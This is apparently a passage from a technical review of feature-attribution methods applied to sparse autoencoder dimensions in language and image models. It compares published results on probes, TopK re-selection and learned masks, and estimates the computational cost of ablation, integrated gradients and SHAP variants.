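The methods therefore agreed with each other much more than with the measured effects. When Xie and Al-Moubayed steered at every token, none of the neural probe's correlations remained significant.

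The way they averaged the scores explains part of this. For the linear probe, the average score of dimension $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar z_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar z_j$ is the dimension's mean over 2,000 test sentences and $\mu_j$ is its mean over the 100 reference sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference between the means is only sampling noise. If the reference sample happens to contain slightly too much of a dimension, its score has the opposite sign to its weight. This is a good reason to expect the averaged scores to fail at predicting direction, while the plain probe weight reached 0.410.

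The neural probe's slopes vary between sentences, so its average scores are more than noise. But all three methods use the same 100 reference sentences, so an unusual sample can push their scores in the same direction. Agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness because methods that share a reference value or an assumption can share an error, as in the saturation example, where three methods gave scores of zero.

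### Scoring one sentence at a time

Scores for individual sentences avoid the averaging problem. Xie and Al-Moubayed took 100 sentences and collected the 20 dimensions with the largest SHAP scores for each sentence, along with the 20 with the largest average scores. They zeroed each dimension and correlated the effects with both kinds of score. Zeroing an inactive dimension does nothing, so they repeated the analysis with only the active ones:

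| Probe | Predicting | Sentence's own scores, all | Average scores, all | Sentence's own scores, active only | Average scores, active only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Size | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Linear | Direction | 0.135 | −0.158 | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Neural | Size | 0.345 | −0.223 | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Neural | Direction | 0.102 | −0.239 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

When all dimensions were included, a sentence's own scores predicted the size of the effect far better than the average scores did. Among active dimensions alone, this advantage disappeared, and for the neural probe the average scores predicted better. Much of the apparent success had come from distinguishing active dimensions from inactive ones. Restricting the comparison to active dimensions would also be useful for image classifiers, where nearly every dimension is inactive.

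The sentence's own scores still did better than the average scores on direction, but only because the average scores got the direction wrong. Correlations of 0.144 and 0.094 are still weak.

A further test used edits with a known effect on sentiment. Xie and Al-Moubayed either deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence or added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. They measured how often a dimension whose activity had changed got a higher score than a randomly chosen dimension. With SHAP, the rate was 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions, where chance is 0.5.

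They conclude that attribution detects the presence of a feature's influence more reliably than its absence, and suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many dimensions. The design may also favour insertions, because the added clause comes at the end of the sentence, next to the token whose code they analysed, while a deleted word can be anywhere. Average scores also reached 0.792 for insertions, so success on insertions doesn't depend on analysing the particular sentence.

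### Why both results can hold

The two studies differ most in which output they attribute. Guo and colleagues differentiated the same language-model output that they later measured. Xie and Al-Moubayed attributed the output of a probe but measured the effects in GPT-2. Even a perfect explanation of the probe would fail their test if the probe and GPT-2 relied on different dimensions.

Suppose two dimensions always have the same value, and the language model uses only the second. A probe can predict the model's output perfectly using only the first. A correct attribution of that probe then gives the first dimension all the credit, although removing it from the language model doesn't change the model's output.

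Guo and colleagues tested probes too, and linear-probe predictions had the right sign in only 17% to 35% of ablations. These figures are below 50% partly because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a dimension that is inactive there, which counted as a wrong answer. They also prove that the gap between a linear probe's prediction and the gradient's prediction is exactly the sum of three parts:

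- **Curvature:** the slope that a probe fits across many prompts can differ from the model's slope at each prompt.
- **Correlated activity:** the probe's prediction includes the effects of other activations that vary with the dimension, but an intervention doesn't change those activations.
- **Varying edits:** an ablation makes a larger change on some prompts than on others, and the model may be unusually sensitive or insensitive on those prompts.

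These probes had learned to predict the language model's own output. Xie and Al-Moubayed instead trained theirs on human sentiment labels, which adds another possible mismatch with the model. Their measure of GPT-2's sentiment moved in the expected direction for only 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions.

Their results are therefore good evidence against using a probe's attributions to explain the model underneath, but weak evidence against the attribution methods. A fairer test would directly attribute the difference between the "wonderful" and "awful" logits. The two studies also measure success differently, and a method can get nearly every sign right but still rank the sizes badly.

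For an image classifier, we can avoid this mismatch by attributing the class logit and measuring the same logit after each ablation. We can also attribute the output of a linear classifier trained on frozen image vectors if it makes the actual prediction, as in the melanoma example. The mismatch arises only when we use the linear classifier to explain some other output.

### Stable scores can still be wrong

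Some researchers try to remove disagreement between methods. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to ModernBERT, a language model they had trained to classify Alzheimer's disease from text versions of patient records. The six included feature ablation, integrated gradients and input-times-gradient, each with and without an SAE at the last layer. They then trained another network to produce explanations close to a weighted average of the six.

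The study measured how concentrated the scores were and how much they changed when the input or output changed slightly. Feature ablation gave the most concentrated scores of the six methods but was less stable, and adding the SAE reduced its stability further. The results for gradient methods are unclear because one passage reports almost no change in stability with the SAE, while another reports improvements for integrated gradients and input-times-gradient. In the two-class task, the instability measure for input-times-gradient on Alzheimer's cases was 5.61 without the SAE and 5.63 with it, which supports the first passage.

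The combined explanations with the SAE were the most stable, but the training objective included both stability measures. The final scores were for the input text, so the study doesn't test whether the scores for SAE dimensions were right. Stability can't replace checking those scores against interventions on the dimensions, which the study didn't do.

### When a TopK code selects again

Attributing the code of a TopK SAE to a dimension in an earlier layer's SAE is harder, because a small change can replace one active dimension with another.

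Suppose $k = 2$ and the encoder outputs are 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0, so the code is $(5.0, 3.1, 0)$. If removing an earlier dimension lowers the second output by 0.2, the third takes its place and the code becomes $(5.0, 0, 3.0)$. A gradient estimate that keeps the original selection predicts $(5.0, 2.9, 0)$, which misses almost the entire change.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* tested five pairs of TopK SAEs on small Pythia language models and found that zeroing one dimension changed which dimensions the next SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. On the main pair, the median error of the gradient estimate was 0.739, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. Applying the gradient estimate to all the encoder outputs and then reselecting the top $k$ reduced the error to 0.121.

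Re-selection also improved integrated gradients, which worked better than the simple estimate when many dimensions were removed at once. The problem was much smaller for a pair of ReLU SAEs, where the error was 0.075 without re-selection. ReLU dimensions also switch on and off, but their values change gradually near zero instead of jumping.

Re-selection predicted the code better, but on a test of subject–verb agreement it predicted the model's output less accurately. The average error in the predicted logit change was 0.285 with re-selection and 0.146 without it, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change.

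The reconstruction error explains this result. When one dimension replaces another, the decoded activation can change more than the real activation does. In the actual model, the reconstruction error also changes and cancels the excess. The test kept the old reconstruction error, so the excess remained. Anyone who edits an activation and encodes it again therefore needs to recompute the error.

Attribution from a single SAE to a class score avoids re-selection, but the cutoff still affects which dimensions can get credit. With a zero reference, every method except saliency gives a score of zero to a dimension just below the cutoff, and that dimension's evidence becomes part of the reconstruction error. Two nearly identical photographs could therefore have noticeably different lists of important dimensions even if the attribution method made no mistakes.

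### Learned masks

Another approach is to learn a ranking directly. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give every dimension a score and improve the scores by gradient descent:

1. Choose a random number of dimensions to keep.
2. Turn the scores into a soft mask, with values between 0 and 1 that add up to this number.
3. Mix each dimension's actual value with its value from a contrasting prompt, using the mask to set the proportions.
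4. Run the model and adjust the scores so that it favours the original answer more strongly.

Because the size of the set of dimensions changes at every step, the final ranking has to work for both small and large sets. With ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores after the first step are proportional to a weighted form of integrated gradients, minus the average over all dimensions. After later steps, the scores can differ from integrated gradients because the mask no longer has the same value for every dimension.

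Arora and colleagues tested the rankings on SAE dimensions from Llama 3.1 8B. "Compactness" in the table is the share of prompts on which the model still prefers the original answer when it keeps only the top dimensions, averaged over set sizes in a way that gives small sets more influence. "Recovery" compares the preference for the original answer with that of the full model, averaged mostly over larger sets:

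| Task | Compactness, input-times-gradient | Compactness, integrated gradients | Recovery, integrated gradients | Recovery, learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple verb agreement | 0.49 | 0.60 | 1.27 | 4.34 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 0.59 | 0.66 | 1.47 | 8.29 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 0.62 | 0.67 | 1.56 | 7.89 |
| Agreement within a relative clause | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.49 | 6.35 |
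| Addition | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 4.02 |
| Months | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 4.90 |
| Weekdays | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 6.84 |
| Hours | 0.31 | 0.56 | 1.04 | 4.02 |

The learned mask had by far the highest recovery on every task, but this doesn't make it the most faithful. A recovery of 1 means the selected dimensions match the full model's preference on average, so a recovery of 8 means they greatly exaggerate it. Training rewards this exaggeration, which the mask can achieve by keeping dimensions that support the answer and replacing those that oppose it. The mask is useful for finding strong supporting evidence, but it doesn't show how supporting and opposing evidence combined in the original prediction.

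The comparison between the two gradient methods is more relevant here. Integrated gradients had higher compactness on all eight tasks, with the largest gaps on addition and hours. These results are some of the best evidence that the extra steps in integrated gradients can help on SAE dimensions. The SAE comparison included none of the four perturbation methods. The learned mask gives one ranking for a whole task instead of explaining a single prediction.

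### What should carry over to image classifiers

The results of Guo and colleagues are most likely to carry over to vision transformers, which use similar attention and normalisation layers to language models. But one dimension may be active on many patches of an image, and zeroing it everywhere can be a larger change than zeroing it on a few words. The gradient's accuracy could then be lower than 91% to 97%. Convolutional networks with ReLUs need a separate test, because their gradients can change suddenly when a ReLU switches on or off.

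The advantage of integrated gradients should carry over mainly to SAEs in earlier layers, which fits the ResNet-50 results. It should disappear for SAEs placed just before a linear final layer.

Re-selection comes from the TopK rule, so it will also affect studies that trace dimensions through several SAEs in an image model. The 74% to 89% figure may not hold for image models, because it depends on how close the encoder outputs are to the cutoff.

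The results for learned masks are harder to transfer to image classifiers because they rely on pairs of prompts that differ in a controlled way. Arora and colleagues tried the method on a vision transformer with one photograph of a dog and a cat, using a pixelated copy as the contrasting image. They scored image patches instead of SAE dimensions, so this shows only that the training procedure can run on an image model. A proper test would need pairs of images that differ in one visual property, like the edited bird pictures Klotz and colleagues used to check what SAE dimensions represent.

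## What each method costs

All seven methods encode the image only once. After that, nearly all the computation happens in the downstream network, so we can compare the methods by counting passes through it. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so computing one gradient, which requires a forward and a backward pass, takes about as much as three forward passes.

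This rule comes from training, where the backward pass computes derivatives with respect to both the weights and the activations. Attribution needs only the activation derivatives. Software that skips the weight derivatives can bring the compute for a backward pass closer to that of one forward pass, so the totals below for gradient methods are on the high side.

### Counting passes

The table gives the number of forward-pass equivalents each method needs for one image and one class, where $k$ is the number of active dimensions. The last column gives the number needed to score every dimension in a code as long as PatchSAE's.

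| Method | Formula | $k = 32$ | All 49,152 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Input-times-gradient | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Feature ablation | $k + 1$ | 33 | 49,153 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | $3 \times 50$ | 150 | 150 |
| Shapley sampling, 25 orders | $25k + 1$ | 801 | 1,228,801 |
| KernelSHAP | $2k + 2{,}048$ | 2,112 | 100,352 |

The formulas for the first five methods follow Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, but those for ablation and Shapley sampling include one extra run for the starting code. The KernelSHAP formula gives SHAP's default number of masks. LIME and KernelSHAP both need one forward pass per mask.

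If a forward pass takes one millisecond, scoring 50,000 images, each with 32 active dimensions, takes 2.5 minutes with input-times-gradient and 27.5 minutes with ablation. Integrated gradients takes about 2 hours, Shapley sampling 11 hours and KernelSHAP 29 hours.

With a zero reference, the extra passes in the last column are unnecessary because they are spent on dimensions that score zero anyway. Shapley sampling would take about 20 minutes per image instead of less than a second.

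### When ablation is cheaper than integrated gradients

Perturbation methods need at least one run per feature, as Zhang and colleagues note, which is why gradient methods have a reputation for needing less computation. Ablating the 150,528 input values of a 224 × 224 colour image one at a time takes about a thousand times as much computation as integrated gradients with 50 steps. But a sparse code may have only 32 values to ablate, which takes less than a quarter as much computation as integrated gradients.

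With $m$ steps, ablation is cheaper whenever

$$k + 1 < 3m$$

With 50 steps, the two methods take the same compute at $k = 149$, which is also the typical number of active dimensions at one position in PatchSAE. If a backward pass takes only as much compute as a forward pass, the two are equal at $k = 99$ instead.

Integrated gradients compares better with ablation when it uses fewer steps. The CLIP codes that Dreyer and colleagues studied have 64 active dimensions, so ablating each in turn would take 65 passes, while the 10 steps of integrated gradients they used take about 30. Saliency and input-times-gradient take less compute than ablation in all of these cases.

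### Several classes, several references and repeated runs

Perturbation methods have another advantage when we want to explain several classes. A forward pass computes the logits for all classes at once, so the same 33 runs give ablation scores for every class. SHAP likewise accepts a model with several outputs and returns separate scores for each.

Gradient methods normally need a separate backward pass for each class. Input-times-gradient takes as much compute as $1 + 2c$ forward passes for $c$ classes, so with 32 active dimensions it takes more compute than ablation for more than 16 classes. Explaining all 1,000 ImageNet classes takes the equivalent of 2,001 forward passes. Attributing the margin between two classes needs only one backward pass.

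Using several reference codes multiplies the number of forward passes the perturbation methods need. When the user supplies a background dataset, SHAP fills in the missing features from each background example and averages the outputs, so 2,112 masks with 100 reference codes require 211,200 forward passes. For larger problems, SHAP's documentation suggests using a single reference value or summarising the dataset with k-means clustering.

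Methods that use random samples also need extra passes to reduce or measure their noise. In the earlier example, where a dimension's contribution had a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, reducing the standard error to 0.01 took 2,500 orders, or 80,001 passes with 32 active dimensions. The error in Shapley sampling can be estimated from the changes already recorded, but for KernelSHAP and LIME the most direct check is to repeat the calculation with new masks. Five KernelSHAP runs with the default settings take 10,560 passes.

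If the masks were sampled independently, we can measure how much the scores vary without running the network again. We randomly resample the masks we have already run, refit the regression to each resample, and compare the resulting scores.

The regression itself takes very little compute for a short code. With 32 dimensions and 2,112 masks, setting it up takes about two million multiplications, fewer than one ViT-B/16 block performs on each image patch. With all 49,152 dimensions, a standard least-squares solver would have to store a matrix with 2.4 billion entries, or about 19 gigabytes at double precision.

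### How much of the network comes after the SAE

The computation in one pass ranges from a single matrix product to almost a complete run of the classifier. If an SAE sits on a pooled vector of 512 numbers, followed by a linear layer with 1,000 classes, one pass takes 512,000 multiplications, and all 2,112 KernelSHAP passes take about 1.1 billion. A small classifier such as ResNet-18 needs more than that to process one image. KernelSHAP is unnecessary here, though, because multiplying each dimension's value by $w \cdot d_i$ gives the same scores.

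Lim and colleagues placed PatchSAE after the 11th of 12 transformer blocks, so a downstream pass takes about a twelfth as much computation as a full pass. Scoring 32 dimensions would take about as much computation as three full passes with ablation and 176 with KernelSHAP. If the SAE came after the first block instead, these figures would rise to 30 and 1,936.

These counts assume that each run starts from the code. Some methods in Captum's *Layer Attribution*, such as LayerConductance, take the image as input and run the whole model at every step, with 50 steps by default. They also follow a path from a reference image to the actual image, so they don't compute integrated gradients on the code. We can avoid both problems by wrapping the decoder and the downstream network in one function that takes the code as input.

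The decoder can cost more than the network that follows it. For each position, multiplying a full PatchSAE code by the decoder matrix takes about 37.7 million multiplications. The weight matrices in the one remaining transformer block take about 7.1 million. We can avoid most of this work because the decoder is linear:

- For ablation, decode the image once and subtract $z_i d_i$ from the result for each dimension.
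- For masks, add up the decoder directions of only the active dimensions that the mask keeps.
- For integrated gradients with a zero reference, decode once and scale the result at each step. Then average the gradients with respect to the activation, and multiply by the decoder directions at the end.

With 149 active dimensions, decoding one position takes only about 114,000 multiplications.

### Codes with a row for every patch

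If all 197 positions have the typical 149 active entries, PatchSAE has about 29,353 per image. Scoring each entry separately takes 29,354 passes with ablation, 60,754 with KernelSHAP and 733,826 with Shapley sampling. Saliency and input-times-gradient still take 3 passes, and integrated gradients still takes 150.

We usually want one score per dimension, which lets us switch a dimension on or off at every patch at once. The number of passes then depends on how many different dimensions are active anywhere in the image. With 1,000 active dimensions, ablation takes 1,001 passes, KernelSHAP 4,048 and Shapley sampling 25,001. Ablation then needs nearly seven times as much compute as integrated gradients, although it would need less for a pooled code with 32 active dimensions.

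When we group values this way, Captum gives every value in a group the score of the whole group. Adding up the scores over 197 positions, as we would for a gradient method, then gives a result 197 times too large. For KernelSHAP, Captum has an option to return one score per group, which avoids this mistake.

### Batching and memory

Pass counts measure computation, but running time also depends on how many passes run at once. A graphics processor (GPU) can often process a batch of 32 altered codes in much less than 32 times the time it takes to process one. In all the perturbation methods, we can choose the next code without knowing the result of the previous one, so all of them can run in batches. Even in Shapley sampling, we can choose the whole order in advance.

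Captum's default settings can make perturbation methods run slower than necessary. Its layer methods that follow a path, such as LayerConductance, run all 50 steps in one batch, while its Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP process one altered input at a time unless the user raises `perturbations_per_eval`. Raising this setting doesn't change the number of passes, but it can greatly reduce the running time. It works only if the model returns a separate output for each input in the batch.

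Memory limits batch size, and gradient methods need more of it per pass. A backward pass uses the intermediate results from the forward pass, so the software must keep them for every layer after the code. A forward pass alone can discard each layer's results once later layers no longer need them. Running 50 steps of integrated gradients in one batch means storing 50 sets of intermediate results. If they don't fit, Captum can split the steps into smaller batches, which takes the same number of passes but usually more time.

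Storing full codes can also use a lot of memory. One full PatchSAE code takes 39 megabytes at single precision, so 50 copies take 1.9 gigabytes. The decoded activations for the same 50 steps take only 30 megabytes, which is another reason to decode once and scale the result.

### Measured running times

Published running times show how much actual speed can differ from what the pass counts suggest. The two sets of measurements below are for attribution to pixels or image regions, not code dimensions, and every run goes through the whole classifier.

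Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, timed several attribution methods on ImageNet photographs. KernelSHAP scored 50 superpixels, which are regions of similar neighbouring pixels, using 1,024 masks. Integrated gradients scored individual pixels. The average times in seconds per image were:

| Classifier | KernelSHAP on 50 regions | Integrated gradients on pixels |
|---|---|---|
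| ResNet-50 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.35 | 3.05 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.70 | 1.08 |
| Average | 0.82 | 1.64 |

KernelSHAP was faster than integrated gradients on all three classifiers, and twice as fast on average. If integrated gradients used 50 steps, KernelSHAP should have taken about seven times as long, based on the number of passes each method makes.

Batching may explain the difference. KernelSHAP passes many masked inputs to the model together, and on ResNet-50 each mask took only about 0.4 milliseconds. If integrated gradients used 50 steps, each would have taken 16 milliseconds, which is plausible if the steps ran one at a time. But Prabhakaran and colleagues don't report the number of steps or the hardware, so integrated gradients may have used many more steps.

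They also varied the number of masks for their own method, which runs KernelSHAP on shapes extracted from the image. Increasing the number from 32 to 256 improved the deletion result from 0.264 to 0.244, where lower is better, but increasing it to 4,096 left the result unchanged to three decimal places. The time, which includes running the deletion and insertion tests, rose from 2.04 to 4.64 seconds. The default of 2,112 masks may be more than we need for ranking a short code, though individual scores can still change after the test result stops changing.

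Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025), in *SSplain*, measured times on an ordinary processor, an Intel Core i7-9700K, without a GPU. They used 224 × 224 retinal images with an Inception classifier, and 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits with a small network called LeNet-5. KernelSHAP and LIME each used 200 samples. Occlusion is a form of feature ablation that covers one small window of the image at a time. The times in seconds per image were:

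| Images | KernelSHAP | LIME | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal images | 29.57 | 27.86 | 114.60 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

KernelSHAP took almost 130 times as long on the retinal images, with the same number of samples. We would expect most of this increase from the larger network and larger images, so the time per pass matters as much as the number of passes.

The number of runs doesn't fully explain the difference in running time between the methods. On the retinal images, occlusion moved a 16 × 16 window 4 pixels at a time, which gives at least 2,809 positions. That is 14 times as many runs as KernelSHAP, but occlusion took only about four times as long. KernelSHAP may have spent much of its time on the regression. Sunger and colleagues describe separate scores for each colour channel, which suggests that they didn't group the pixels, and fitting a linear model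 to so many features can be slow. A regression on 32 code dimensions would not have this problem.

Sunger and colleagues describe gradient methods as faster because these methods need only a single backward pass, but they did not time them. Integrated gradients, which they also tested, needs more than one backward pass.

### Ranking by gradient, then ablating

When a code has many active dimensions, we can use a cheap gradient method to choose which ones to ablate:

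1. Run one forward and one backward pass, and compute the input-times-gradient score of every active dimension. If the code has a row for every patch, add up each dimension's scores over the patches.
2. Rank the dimensions by the absolute value of their scores, so that the list includes dimensions that count against the class, and keep the top $t$.
3. Ablate each of these dimensions at every patch, using the same reference value as in the first step, and replace the estimated scores with the measured ones.
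4. Ablate a random sample of the remaining dimensions. If any of them has a large effect, make the list longer or rank the dimensions again with integrated gradients.

The first three steps take $3 + t$ forward-pass equivalents, where $t$ is the number of top dimensions ablated. The unchanged code needs no extra pass because the first forward pass already gives its output. For an image with 1,000 different active dimensions, ablating the top 50 takes 53 forward-pass equivalents, instead of the 1,001 needed to ablate them all. Testing another 20 at random brings the total to 73. For a pooled code with 32 active dimensions, ablating them all is simpler.

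The random sample can reveal dimensions that the gradient underestimated, but not dimensions that can replace one another. We can look for those by ablating groups of dimensions that respond to the same part of the image, which adds only one pass per group.

If the shortlisted dimensions seem to interact, we can compute exact Shapley values for a few of them while keeping all the others on. Captum's exact version goes through every order, which takes $n \times n!$ runs for $n$ dimensions, or about 36 million for ten. Running each subset once gives the same values in $2^n$ runs, or 1,024 for ten. For up to 11 dimensions, this takes fewer runs than KernelSHAP's default and has no sampling noise. The values divide the joint effect of the chosen dimensions among those dimensions, with the others always on, so they can differ from the Shapley values for the full code.
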